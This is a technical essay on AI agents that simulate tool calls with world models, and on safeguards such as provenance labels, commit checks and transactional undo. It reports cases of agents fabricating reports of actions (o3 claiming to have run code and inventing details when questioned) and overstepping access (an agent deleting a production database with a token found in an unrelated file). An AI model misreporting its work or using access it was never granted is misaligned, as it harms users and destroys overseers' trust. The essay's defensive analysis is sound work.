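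Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Most of the individual requests may be harmless, or people may have stopped reading them. In either case, asking a person about every call is weak protection against leaks, because someone who approves 97% of requests is likely to approve a leaked call that looks routine. It makes more sense to have a program block simulated calls and to ask the user once, when the agent has finished simulating and presents its plan.

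## Keeping imagined results apart from observed ones

A gate can keep simulated calls away from real tools, but an agent can still make a real call based on a simulated result. In the record leak on the server, the agent deletes the old backups because its summary records a simulated copy of them as a real one. The deletion is a real call in the execution phase, so a gate that blocks only simulated calls would let it through.

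If an entry in an agent's record isn't marked as observed or predicted, the agent can only guess which it was. People have to make the same kind of guess about their memories.

### How people sort memories from imaginings

Someone who only imagined locking the front door may later remember locking it. Mental images leave traces in memory, so the brain needs some way to tell these from traces of real events. Psychologists call this ability *reality monitoring*, and Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye did much of the early work on it. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* distinguishes it from *reality testing*, which concerns what a person is perceiving now.

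According to Johnson's source-monitoring framework, which *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* summarises, people infer a memory's source from cues because memories aren't labelled with their source. Plenty of sensory detail and a clear context suggest a real event, while traces of mental effort suggest imagination. This usually works, but a vivid daydream can have the features of a real memory.

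A language model that reads an unlabelled record also relies on cues, such as the wording of an entry, to tell imagined results from observed ones. These cues are weak if the world model imitates the real environment's output exactly, as some builders instruct it to do.

### A threshold for what seems real

People can mistake real things for imagined ones, as well as the reverse. In 1910 Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. All the participants took the pictures for their own imagination.

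Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, ran a modern version online with about 270 people. Each participant imagined a striped pattern while watching flickering visual noise, and rated how vivid the imagined pattern was. On the last trial, without warning, a real striped pattern slowly faded into the noise until it was barely visible. Its stripes ran either in the direction the participant was imagining or at right angles to it. The researchers then asked whether the pattern had been real or imagined. They could ask each person only once, because people who know that a real pattern may appear start looking for it.

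The experiment compared three explanations. If the brain keeps imagery and perception separate, it should make no difference which pattern a person imagines. If the brain discounts whatever it is trying to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, people should judge a matching pattern real less often. The third possibility is that the two signals add up and the brain checks only whether the total is strong enough:

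$$p + i > \theta$$

Here $p$ is the strength of the signal from the eyes, $i$ the strength of the imagined signal and $\theta$ the threshold above which something seems real. Suppose the threshold is 10. A faint pattern with a strength of 6 and a matching mental image with a strength of 5 would each fall short, but together they would seem real. A vivid mental image with a strength of 11 would also seem real, even with no pattern.

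The results fit the third explanation. When the real pattern matched the imagined one, 41% of participants judged it real, compared with 25% when it didn't match. Among participants with a matching pattern, those who judged it real reported more vivid imagery (an average rating of 3.12, against 2.16 for the rest).

To check whether some participants had mistakenly rated the real pattern instead of their imagery, Dijkstra and Fleming repeated the experiment with 339 people and showed them no pattern. Those who wrongly believed they had seen one still reported more vivid imagery than the others, 2.80 against 2.29.

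Dijkstra's group then looked for the threshold in the brain. In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), participants in a scanner imagined stripes sloping left or right while watching a noisy screen, and reported whether it showed a real pattern, which it did half the time. There were 26 participants, according to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain*. They reported a pattern more often when they were imagining the same one they were looking for, even if the screen showed only noise. They knew that real patterns might appear, so the confusion doesn't depend on surprise.

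Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area near the temples, predicted whether a participant would call a pattern real. The researchers think that this area adds up the signals from imagery and perception, and that the anterior insula compares the total with a threshold. As Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* explains, they haven't yet shown cause and effect. To do that, they would need to stimulate the fusiform gyrus and see whether things then seem more or less real.

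Feeling certain apparently does not protect people from confusing imagination with reality. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) also asked participants how confident they were, and their title states the result: *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*. This is a reason to be wary of relying on an agent's confidence that something happened, although only tests on agents could show whether their confidence is equally uninformative.

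Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) argue in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* that a brain with a separate system for imagination would avoid confusing imagination with perception. But that system would have to duplicate everything the perceptual system has learned about how the world behaves, which would be a very inefficient use of neural resources. Reusing the perceptual system avoids this duplication but makes it necessary to monitor what is imagined and what is perceived.

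They also doubt that any single cue is enough. Imagined scenes often lack detail, but some tasks require detailed ones. Deliberate control is a sign of imagination, but images can come to mind involuntarily, and people use similar control to direct their attention to real objects.

A program can keep imagined and observed results apart by storing them in separate records, which takes little extra storage. The risk of confusing them returns only when a language model reads both records as one stream of text.

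### False claims that stay in the history

Language models can also generate false states without a separate simulator. *Grounded Iterative Language Planning* (Song and Cai, 2026) studied agents that write down each action along with the changes they expect it to cause. The tasks are networks of interdependent items, such as workflow steps or the parts of a broken system. Each item has a status, such as pending, completed or failed.

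They count a claim as hallucinated if the agent expects an item's status to change in a way that doesn't match what really happens. Two of their measures matter here:

- The *hallucinated-state rate* is the share of the agent's claims about items that are false.
- *Propagation depth* is the average number of later steps that build on a false claim before the agent recovers or the task ends.

In one example, an agent working through six tasks writes that task 3 is complete, although it is still pending. It then tries to start task 5, which depends on task 3, and the environment rejects the attempt. The agent responds with three more false claims and runs out of time.

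Propagation depth comes closer to measuring a record leak than the hallucinated-state rate does, because it counts the steps in which the agent relies on a hallucinated claim. The hallucinated-state rate can be high without a leak, since a wrong prediction is harmless as long as the agent treats it as a prediction.

Song and Cai's remedy combines the language model with a small trained network that predicts the effects of each possible action. The network's predictions go into the prompt, and the language model drafts an action and its expected changes. A program then compares the set of items the language model expects to change, $S$, with the set the network expects to change, $\hat{S}$:

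$$C = \frac{|S \cap \hat{S}|}{|S \cup \hat{S}|}$$

If $C$ is below 0.30, the program lists the disagreements and prompts the language model to revise its draft. A further check requests a safer action if the network predicts a high risk.

| Setting and measure | Language model alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents: tasks solved | 66.8% | 83.8% |
| Simulated agents: tasks of more than ten steps solved | 47.1% | 75.8% |
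| Simulated agents: hallucinated-state rate | 20.5% | 7.9% |
| Simulated agents: propagation depth | 2.45 steps | 1.51 steps |
| Live GPT-4o-mini: hallucinated-state rate | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| Live GPT-4o-mini: tasks solved | 100% | 100% |

The figures for simulated agents come from a program that imitates a language model's behaviour, which Song and Cai tuned to just five live runs of GPT-4o-mini. The live results, from 80 runs of the language model alone and 76 with the network, are better evidence and show a large drop in false claims. But the live tasks took at most eight steps and the agents solved all of them with or without the network, so these results can't show that the false claims did any harm.

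Song and Cai also estimate how much the comparison should help. If it catches a share $\alpha$ of the false drafts, and revision repairs a share $\beta$ of those, a share $1 - \alpha\beta$ remains. With their estimates of 0.83 and 0.93, that is about 23%. The calculation assumes that a correction never spoils a correct draft. That assumption can fail: in a separate live test on 12 tasks that involved looking up facts in a database, some corrections disturbed good choices. The agent solved nine tasks instead of ten, though that difference is too small to mean much.

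The formula also misses some errors. If the language model predicts that tasks 3 and 7 will change and the network predicts that only task 3 will, $C$ is 0.5, which is too high to trigger a revision even if task 7 does not change. Because $C$ compares only which items change, it also treats a claim that a task was completed as in full agreement with a prediction that it failed.

A better predictor would not help in the server case, because the agent's error was to treat a simulated copy of the backups as a real one. The simulation may have accurately predicted what a real copy would do, in which case the network's prediction would match it and the program would not trigger a revision.

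### Nine models with a perfect simulator

Qian and colleagues tested whether agents benefit from simulation when the predictions are always right. They gave nine models four kinds of interactive task: crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, finding a place in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment in its current state, so any harm had to come from how the agents used it or from the turns it took up.

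Each model worked without the simulator, with the option of using it, and under instructions to simulate before acting. The table gives average success rates, and its second column gives the share of episodes in which the model used the simulator at least once when use was optional.

| Model | Used it by choice | No simulator | Optional | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
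| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

With the simulator as an option, six models did worse, one did the same and two improved by a point or two. Each model tried each task only once per condition, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. When forced to simulate, all nine models did worse, and the drop was much larger.

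Part of that drop probably occurred because simulating left fewer turns for acting. Each episode could last at most 15 turns, and in the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulation uses up a turn just as a real action does. When forced to simulate, GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulation calls in episodes of 14.4 turns, which left about two turns for acting. Qian and colleagues report no meaningful difference in episode length between the conditions, but their average across models rose from about 8.6 turns without the simulator to 12.7 with forced simulation.

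The turn limit can't explain every drop in success. On the frozen lake, where episodes are short, GPT-5-mini used only about half its turns under forced simulation, yet its success fell from 86% to 67%. Looking ahead should help on this task because a wrong step ends the game, and it did help the more capable GPT-5, whose success rose from 77% without the simulator to 89% when it could choose to use it and 91% when it was forced to.

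To find out why simulation helped or hurt, the researchers examined 60 cases by hand and then had GPT-4o classify the rest. GPT-4o chose the same main reason as the researchers in 82% of the 60 cases. In the interactive tasks, simulation hurt more often than it helped. It helped when it improved the agent's plan or its understanding of the situation, and hurt when the agent repeated the same actions, kept replanning without making progress, misread the result or lost track of its goal. Agents that called the simulator more often also succeeded less often, though this may be because difficult tasks prompted more calls.

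Qian and colleagues also used four sets of questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. When simulation was optional, GPT-5 never used it, and only the two Llama models used it on more than a tenth of the questions. Average accuracy changed by at most one point, and simulation helped about as often as it hurt. Models tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it, and a plausible video could reinforce a wrong guess. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several rival guesses and comparing them.

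A better video generator made almost no difference, and the researchers conclude that the generator's quality wasn't the main problem. But they tested this with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which used the original generator on 0 to about 1% of such questions, so a better one had little chance to help.

Training may help more. After training on 531 successful examples, the smallest Qwen model used the simulator more and improved from 45% to 48% on the frozen lake, but it did not improve on a type of question that wasn't in its training examples. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle simulation better.

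The researchers didn't directly measure how often an agent mistook a simulated move for a real one. This mistake could explain some of the repeated actions, since an agent that believes it has already moved will plan from the wrong square. The record format did little to prevent it. The pseudocode in the January 2026 preprint by Qian and colleagues labels each result as simulated or real, but the version published in July omits the label.

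### Lost files and invented actions

In July 2025 a coding agent lost a user's files after a similar mistake. Product manager Anuraag Gupta had asked Google's Gemini CLI to move the contents of a folder into a new one. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* records that the agent's command to create the folder failed, that the agent didn't detect the failure, and that its attempts to move the files there overwrote all but one of them. When a target folder is missing, a move command can give the file the folder's name instead, so each file would have replaced the one before it.

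Gemini CLI treated the result it expected from a command as one it had observed, and every later command was a real, intended call. The agent wasn't using a world model, so this was not strictly a record leak.

Models have also reported actions they never took. In April 2025 the research group Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often did this. For example, it claimed to have run code on a laptop, although it had no tool for running code. When users questioned such claims, the model often defended them by making up more details.

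OpenAI later tested whether its models invent observations by removing the images from a set of questions about charts. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, did so 9% of the time. Even at the lower rate, an agent that makes thousands of decisions could act on many things it never saw.

When a model claims to have run code that it never ran, it's unclear whether it has confused imagining with doing or has merely produced the kind of report that usually follows a task. In either case, the program can attach the executor's own log of calls and results to the report, so that the person relying on it can see that the call was never made.

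### Labels the model can't change

The Gemini CLI and o3 cases both suggest that a model shouldn't determine what counts as observed. The surrounding program is better placed to do so because it can identify the source of each result. When a result arrives, the program can attach a *provenance label*, marking it "observed" if the executor returned it or "predicted" if the world model did.

The label that marks a result as imagined or observed has to be stored where the model can't change it, such as in a separate database field. If the label were only a word in the text, the model could drop it from a summary or write "observed" next to a result it had imagined. The program can still show the model a copy of the label, which may help it reason correctly, but any check should use the stored original.

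On the server, the relevant entries would look like this:

| Step | Entry | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | List of old backups on the server | Executor | Observed |
| 12 | "Copy to second machine succeeded" | World model | Predicted |
| 32 | "Old backups copied" | Agent's summary of step 12 | Predicted |

The last row matters most because labels are most easily lost in summaries. A summary that draws on any prediction should therefore carry the label "predicted".

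A summary of real observations can also be wrong. If the copy had really run and failed, a careless summary might still describe it as successful. The safest approach is to label only the executor's own output "observed" and to link each summary to the entries it came from.

### Separate stores

Labels are easier to maintain if an agent keeps predictions and observations in separate records, as Ganapavarapu and Patel's agents do. A language-model agent can also start the execution phase with a fresh context that contains only the observed record and the chosen plan.

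In the server example, the predicted message about the copy would then stay in the simulation store, so it would not be in the history the agent condensed at step 32. The plan would still list copying the backups as a call to make before the deletion.

The plan is the weak point because it has to pass from one store to the other. A sentence such as "now that the backups are safe, delete the originals" would carry the imagined backups across as if they had been made. A plan that lists only calls, without describing their results, makes this less likely. But it also leaves out the reasons for the plan, which the agent may need if a call fails. The agent could look them up in the simulation store, where everything is labeled "predicted".

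### Tracking what feeds a real call

Labels protect the server only if something checks them before a real call goes through. *Data-flow tracking* follows each piece of data from its source to the calls that use it. CaMeL, a 2025 system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, does this to protect agents from malicious instructions hidden in documents. It records where each value came from and checks that record before a tool receives the value.

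The same method would catch some record leaks. Suppose the world model invents a folder name in a simulated directory listing, and the agent later passes that name to a real delete command. The program can detect that the name came from a prediction and block the call.

The leaked backup copy is harder to catch because the delete command contains only the names of the original files, which the agent did observe. The false belief that a copy exists affects the agent's decision to delete them but doesn't appear in the command. To be safe, a program could treat everything the model writes after reading a prediction as tainted, but this would block every plan that came out of a simulation, and the agent simulates so that predictions can influence what it does.

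A workable compromise is to let predictions guide the choice of action but not prove that it is safe. For the few tools that can do irreversible harm, the builder lists the facts the agent must observe before using them. Deleting a backup might require an observed entry showing that a copy exists elsewhere. Moving files might require one showing that the target folder exists. That requirement would have stopped Gemini CLI after the failed command.

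When the agent on the server tries to delete the old backups, the program searches for an observed copy and finds only the entries from steps 12 and 32, both labelled "predicted". It blocks the deletion and reports that the copy has only been simulated. The agent can then actually make the copy, and the program allows the same delete command once the executor has returned a result confirming that the copy exists.

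This works only if the builder thought of the right facts. The agent could also list the entries that each risky call relies on, so that the program can look up their labels. That would cover cases the builder didn't foresee, but an agent that has forgotten it is relying on a simulated copy would leave that entry off the list.

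## Carrying out a simulated plan: checks, delays and undoing

An agent can keep simulated calls away from real tools, label every prediction correctly and still do damage when it carries out its plan. The world model may have been wrong, or the real environment may have changed since the simulation. On the server, for example, a colleague might have started restoring files from one of the old backups that the agent plans to delete. The last chance to catch either problem is at the commit, when the program releases a planned action to the executor.

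### Five steps before an action becomes real

1. **Sort the effects.** The program looks up whether each call in the plan has an undoable, compensable or final effect.
2. **Hold the action.** The call waits in a queue, and the program prepares any changes where other programs can't see them.
3. **Read the real state afresh.** The program queries the real environment for the facts that the plan depends on, even if the agent has simulated them or observed them earlier.
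4. **Compare.** The program checks these facts against what the plan assumed.
5. **Release or replan.** If they match, the executor carries out the call. If they don't, the program cancels the rest of the plan and gives the agent the new observations.

The classes in step 1 resemble those in *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for controlling when an agent's actions take effect.

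| Class | Example | What to do before release |
|---|---|---|
| Undoable | Editing a file | Save the old version |
| Compensable | Buying storage that the seller takes back for a fee | Check the fee and the deadline |
| Final | Sending an email, or deleting the only copy of a file | Check every fact the plan relies on, and ask a person if an error would be serious |

The program can't always delay an effect, even one that can be undone. It can keep file edits in a private folder until the commit, but a purchase takes effect as soon as the shop receives the order, even if the shop would later refund it. If the program can't classify a call, the safest choice is to treat it as final.

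In step 4, the program should compare only the facts that would change the decision, such as whether anyone is using the old backups. A busy server changes all the time, so a program that compared everything would cancel plans over irrelevant changes, such as a new line in a log file.

The state can also change after the program reads it but before the program releases the call. Some tools accept a condition with the call, such as deleting a file only if it is still the version the program read, and check and act in one step. If a tool has no such option, the program can only keep the interval short.

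In a plan with several calls, a call often depends on the result of the one before it, so the program has to repeat the last three steps before each call that could do harm. The simulation helps by providing an expected result to compare with the real one.

### A cleanup script that deletes the wrong folder

The cleanup script that Imgrund and colleagues use as an example looks safe in simulation. It is supposed to delete leftover files from a folder called "bin" inside a software project. It finds the project through a variable that GitHub Actions, a service for building and testing code, normally sets to the project's location. In the simulation, the variable is set, so the world model predicts that only the leftover files will be deleted.

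The variable is empty on the agent's machine, so the path in the script becomes "/bin". This is the folder where the operating system keeps many of its basic programs, and the script deletes those instead.

Simulating the script again would probably not help, since the world model would make the same assumption. The commit procedure would catch the error as follows. The program classes the deletion as final and holds it. It then works out on the real machine which folder the script refers to and compares that folder with the one in the plan. They differ, so it cancels the deletion and tells the agent that the variable is empty. A fresh reading of something less relevant, such as the free disk space, would have missed the problem. (Many shells can also refuse to run a script that uses an unset variable, which would prevent this particular error without any comparison.)

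### How often world models mispredict difficult scripts

To measure such errors, Imgrund and colleagues had a free language model write 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven kinds of difficulty. They asked two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model (CWM), to predict what each script would print within 30 seconds and its exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. They then ran the scripts in a sandbox and counted only exact matches.

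| Difficulty | Qwen: exit code | Qwen: output | CWM: exit code | CWM: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy computation | 72% | 48% | 56% | 31% |
| Chance or timing | 94% | 31% | 92% | 9% |
| Missing knowledge of the system | 95% | 41% | 85% | 9% |
| Devices, networks and the clock | 87% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Very long output | 87% | 25% | 26% | 16% |
| Misleading code | 100% | 91% | 90% | 31% |
| Instructions hidden in the script | 100% | 96% | 99% | 55% |
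| **All scripts** | **91%** | **48%** | **77%** | **23%** |

The exit-code results are less impressive than they look because 612 of the 700 scripts ended without an error, so a model that always predicted success would have scored 87%. Qwen-AgentWorld scored slightly higher than that, and CWM scored lower.

Both models also predicted success too often. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exit code correctly for 97% of the scripts that succeeded, but for only 49% of the 75 that ran out of time or memory. For CWM, the figures were 88% and 1%. Another 13 scripts ended with an error. Qwen-AgentWorld identified about four of these, and CWM identified one. An agent that simulates an action to check whether it will fail needs the world model to be accurate in exactly these cases.

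The researchers separately tested the models' predictions of running time, with a limit of one hour per script. Both models underestimated it in 95% of cases. About a fifth of the scripts were still running after an hour, yet CWM predicted less than a second for 90% of all the scripts, and Qwen-AgentWorld did so for 19%. In one case, Qwen-AgentWorld gave the correct answer to a famous calculation that the script failed to finish in an hour. It may have reproduced the answer from its training data without estimating how long the script would take.

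These percentages show which kinds of error a builder should expect, but they don't measure how often world models err in ordinary use, because the scripts were deliberately difficult and harmless differences in the output counted as errors.

### Errors that better training can't remove

Imgrund and colleagues consider the first four difficulties in the table inherent and the last three fixable. Better language models should miscount less often in long outputs and be harder to mislead. Qwen-AgentWorld already ignored most of the hidden instructions, perhaps because a model trained to predict the effects of scripts learns that comments have none.

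The inherent errors have four causes. No program can predict the running time of every other program, which follows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. When several processes race to write to the same place, a world model that gives one answer can be right only by luck. The other two causes are facts that the script doesn't contain. In one test, both models predicted that a recently added option of a common command would work. It does in newer versions of the system, but the sandbox ran an older one, so the command failed. In another test, both predicted that a network connection was active on a machine that had no such connection.

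These errors are "inherent" only in predicting from the text alone. A program with access to the real machine can look up the software version, the network connections and the variable in the cleanup script, so step 3 of the commit procedure removes many of them. Imgrund and colleagues also suggest looking up values such as the date or a random number beforehand and using the same values in the simulation and the real run. Otherwise, the real run could generate new values and differ from the simulation.

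Looking things up doesn't help with races or running times. For races, the researchers suggest simulating the script several times to see whether the result varies, though language models are poor at imitating chance. The researchers also recommend a fixed limit on running time, which protects the server from a script that never ends, but stopping a script halfway can leave files in a state nobody planned for.

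These errors matter more if someone causes them deliberately. An attacker who can influence a script could make its harmful part depend on a fact the world model is likely to guess wrong. The simulation would then show no harm, and the agent would approve the script. Imgrund and colleagues report a success rate of up to 95% for inducing wrong predictions, which matches Qwen-AgentWorld's 5% accuracy on output that depends on devices, networks or the clock. But they published no complete attack on an agent, and a wrong prediction does harm only if the agent acts on it and nothing else stops the action.

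An agent can therefore sensibly use a simulation to reject an action, but not to approve one. If the world model predicts that a deletion will destroy the accounts, the agent has a good reason to stop. A prediction that the deletion will go well is much weaker evidence, given how both models handled failures.

### An obstacle that fades from the imagined road

A world model can also start from an accurate picture of the real state and lose part of it during the rollout. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a driving simulator. The world model summarises the situation in an internal state, which camera images keep up to date while the car drives. When the planner imagines the next steps, the world model has to predict how this state will change without new images.

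The researchers trained a small classifier to tell from the internal state whether there was an obstacle ahead. They tested it on 100 scenes with an obstacle and 100 without, using first the states based on images and then imagined states up to 15 steps later. They measured its performance by the AUC, the chance that it gives a random scene with an obstacle a higher score than a random scene without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

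| State | AUC | Gap between average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Based on images | 0.85 | 4.89 |
| After 1 imagined step | 0.79 | 3.59 |
| After 5 imagined steps | 0.77 | 3.01 |
| After 15 imagined steps | 0.71 | 2.11 |

The planner measured its uncertainty by having five parts of the world model each predict the next state. Strong disagreement between them was supposed to indicate that the model didn't know what would happen. But disagreement predicted obstacles with an AUC of 0.52, about the same as chance, apparently because all five parts missed the obstacle in the same way. A commit rule that released actions whenever the world model seemed certain would therefore have given no protection here.

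When the simulator supplied the obstacles' exact positions, the car avoided all 28 obstacles on its routes. When the researchers removed the positions and the steering aids built around them on one of these routes, the car avoided none of nine obstacles.

The fading may not fully explain those failures, because an AUC of 0.71 means some information survived and the researchers removed the steering aids at the same time. The classifier might also work less well on imagined states simply because it learned from states based on images. Kwon and colleagues reply that such a mismatch would cause one drop at the first step, whereas the AUC kept falling. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since the mismatch could grow as imagined states drift further from real ones. The researchers trained only one world model, tested it only with stationary obstacles, and present the work as a case study.

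If the fading is real, the fresh reading in step 3 is useful even when the environment has not changed, because it restores what the rollout has lost. A longer rollout may have lost more.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder describes the incident in a post (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request. Nine seconds later, the database was gone, apparently along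 with its backups.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume. This is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, since models can invent plausible accounts of their own actions. The agent may not have considered whether the deletion would affect other environments. Either way, the action made sense only if staging alone used the volume, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent checked this.

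The agent wasn't using a world model, so the case only resembles a failed simulated plan. But the commit procedure is meant to help prevent this kind of mistake. Checking the volume again before acting would have shown that production depended on it.

The case also shows that effects can be hard to sort correctly. According to Railway's account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), a customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, was immediate and final. A list that classed "delete volume" as undoable would have been wrong for deletions through that interface. Another customer had lost a database through the same interface less than two weeks earlier. In the support thread, Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee pointed out that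 the documentation described such deletions as permanent.

PocketOS got its data back. Railway keeps separate backups for disasters, and Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane, who wrote before the recovery, had restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted to certain tasks. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the website didn't make the choice obvious.

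A commit procedure in the agent's own program might not have stopped this deletion. The agent sent its request as an ordinary shell command, with a token that nobody had intended for it, and a program that classifies calls by tool would have classified it only as a command. Keeping the token out of reach would have been more reliable. Railway has since added a delay at its own end, so deletions through the programming interface can now be undone for 48 hours (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Every deletion has to pass through the provider, whichever program sends it, much as every command to a muscle has to pass through the motoneurons.

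A delay like this helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and it defeats the purpose of some deletions. If the agent on the full server deleted the old backups and the system kept them for another 48 hours, the disk would stay full during that time.

### Running likely calls before the decision

Every check before a commit makes an agent slower, and agents already spend much of their time waiting for tools. *SPORK* (2026) reports that tools account for between 16% and 37% of the total time on three sets of tasks. Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Act While Thinking*, found higher shares, from 36% for scientific questions to 60% for programming. Some developers therefore guess the agent's next call and run it for real before the agent has decided to make it. The result is ready early if the guess was right, and the program discards it otherwise.

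*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses two models to reduce delays. While a slow, reliable model works on the current step, a fast one predicts its answer, and the program starts the calls that would follow from that prediction. When the real answer arrives, the program keeps the matching call and drops the rest. The agent takes the same actions as it would without the fast model, but sooner.

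Ye and colleagues also calculate how much time this can save. Let $p$ be the chance that the guess leads to the right next call, $\alpha$ the speed of the fast model and $\beta$ the speed of the real calls, both in answers per minute. Over a long task, the time with guessing ($T_s$) relative to the time without it ($T_{\text{seq}}$) approaches

$$\frac{E[T_s]}{E[T_{\text{seq}}]} \rightarrow 1 - \frac{p}{1+p} \cdot \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

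Even perfect, instant guesses would save only half the time, because the basic method looks just one step ahead and so can at best run two calls in the time of one.

In the chess experiment, GPT-5 with little reasoning guessed the moves of GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning. One of its three guesses per move was right 54.7% of the time. At that accuracy, the formula gives a time saving of 35% if guesses are instant, but the measured saving averaged 19.5% over five runs. Guessing takes time, and a correct guess saves little when the reply to the move is obvious.

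A discarded guess in chess wastes only computation, because the early calls only have a model analyze a position. Ye and colleagues assume that discarded calls either have no outside effects or can be reversed, and they warn against guessing ahead with actions such as deleting records or placing orders. Similar time savings therefore can't be expected in work where many of the slow calls have outside effects.

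PASTE, the system that Sui and colleagues built, predicts calls from habits in earlier sessions instead of asking a second model. After a successful web search, for example, agents usually open one of the results, and in 95% of cases the address they open appears word for word in the search output. PASTE stores such a habit as four items:

- the recent types of call, such as a successful search
- the likely next tool, such as one that opens web pages
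- a rule for filling in the details, such as "take the first address in the results"
- the share of past cases in which the prediction was right

The system runs predicted calls only on spare computing capacity and stops them as soon as the agent's own calls need it. Someone also has to write a policy that lists which tools may run early. In the paper's example policy, nothing runs early by default, but web searches may run in full and software package installations may run only as a preview.

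Sui and colleagues' headline result is a 48.5% reduction in completion time, but this is the best case. On average, PASTE was 1.25 and 1.32 times as fast as the two systems they compared it with, or 20% and 24% less time. The newer *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar speedups of 1.27 to 1.35 times for coding agents. Its system runs calls out of order but makes a result visible only after validating that step and every earlier one.

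PASTE made more than 20,000 early calls in the tests. It identified 602 of them, about 3%, as possibly having side effects and stopped those effects from becoming permanent. No task ended with a different result. This is encouraging, but it depends on the policy being correct, because PASTE doesn't check whether a tool is safe. If someone lists a tool as harmless and it isn't, PASTE will run it for real based on a guess. Its most likely prediction was right at most 27.8% of the time, so it often has to try several calls to get one the agent will use.

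### Keeping rejected branches from leaving effects

An agent may also pursue several plans at once and keep the best. Suppose three branches each put together a trip for the same traveller. They have to contact airlines and hotels to check availability, but only one trip should remain at the end. Atomix, the system by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, treats each branch as a *transaction*, a database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all.

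Atomix gives every call a number, its epoch, that fixes its place in the order of work. For each resource, such as a file or a customer account, it also keeps a *frontier*, the number up to which all work on that resource has finished. A transaction with epoch $e$ that touches the resources $R$ may commit only when

$$\text{frontier}(r) \geq e \quad \text{for every } r \in R$$

If an agent with epoch 5 and an agent with epoch 6 both try to change the same file, the epoch 6 agent has to wait for the epoch 5 agent. When branches compete, the frontier moves only after all of them have finished, so a late result can't interfere with a choice the program has already made.

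Atomix keeps changes such as file edits in a buffer until the commit, and discards the buffer if the branch loses. It undoes effects it can't hold back by running compensating actions, such as cancelling a hotel reservation, starting with the latest effect. If a cancellation fails three times, Atomix records the problem for a person to deal with. It holds effects that can't be undone, such as emails, until something outside the branch, such as a person, approves them.

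The researchers tested Atomix on three sets of 30 tasks and made 30% of all tool calls fail at random. They estimate real failure rates at 1 to 10%, so this was a stress test. They compared Atomix with a version that restores a saved snapshot after a failure and tries again, a version that compensates for effects but never retries, and an agent with no protection.

| Tasks completed | Websites | Desktop programs | Customer service |
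|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57.2% | 37.0% | 53.5% |
| Snapshots and retries | 53.2% | 37.1% | 41.0% |
| Compensation without retries | 7.8% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| No protection | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the benefit evidently comes from retrying, because the two versions that retry do far better than the two that don't. Atomix might have a clear advantage over snapshots only in customer service, and even there the margins of error overlap slightly.

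Two smaller tests are more relevant to rejected branches. In one, three branches wrote files in each of 20 tasks. Atomix left no files from losing branches. The other versions left 40, the same as the number of losing branches. In the other test, the agent was to send two emails in each of 600 runs, and only approved emails were supposed to go out. Atomix let no unapproved emails out, while the unprotected agent sent all 1,200. Undoing and retrying can make matters worse when an effect can't be reversed. The version with snapshots sent 1,351 emails, because restoring a snapshot doesn't recall an email and the retry sent some of them again.

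Atomix relies on people to classify each tool's effects and write its compensating action, and on the program that coordinates the branches to report correctly when they have finished. If a branch hangs, other work on the same resource waits until a timeout. The prototype runs as a single process and keeps its list of completed calls in memory, so it might repeat some of them after a crash.

### Calls that nobody can take back

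After an agent discards a result, the company that supplied it can still have a record of the request. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by several of the Atomix researchers, examines this problem. A *ghost tool call* is a call that an agent makes early and then abandons, but that an outsider has seen.

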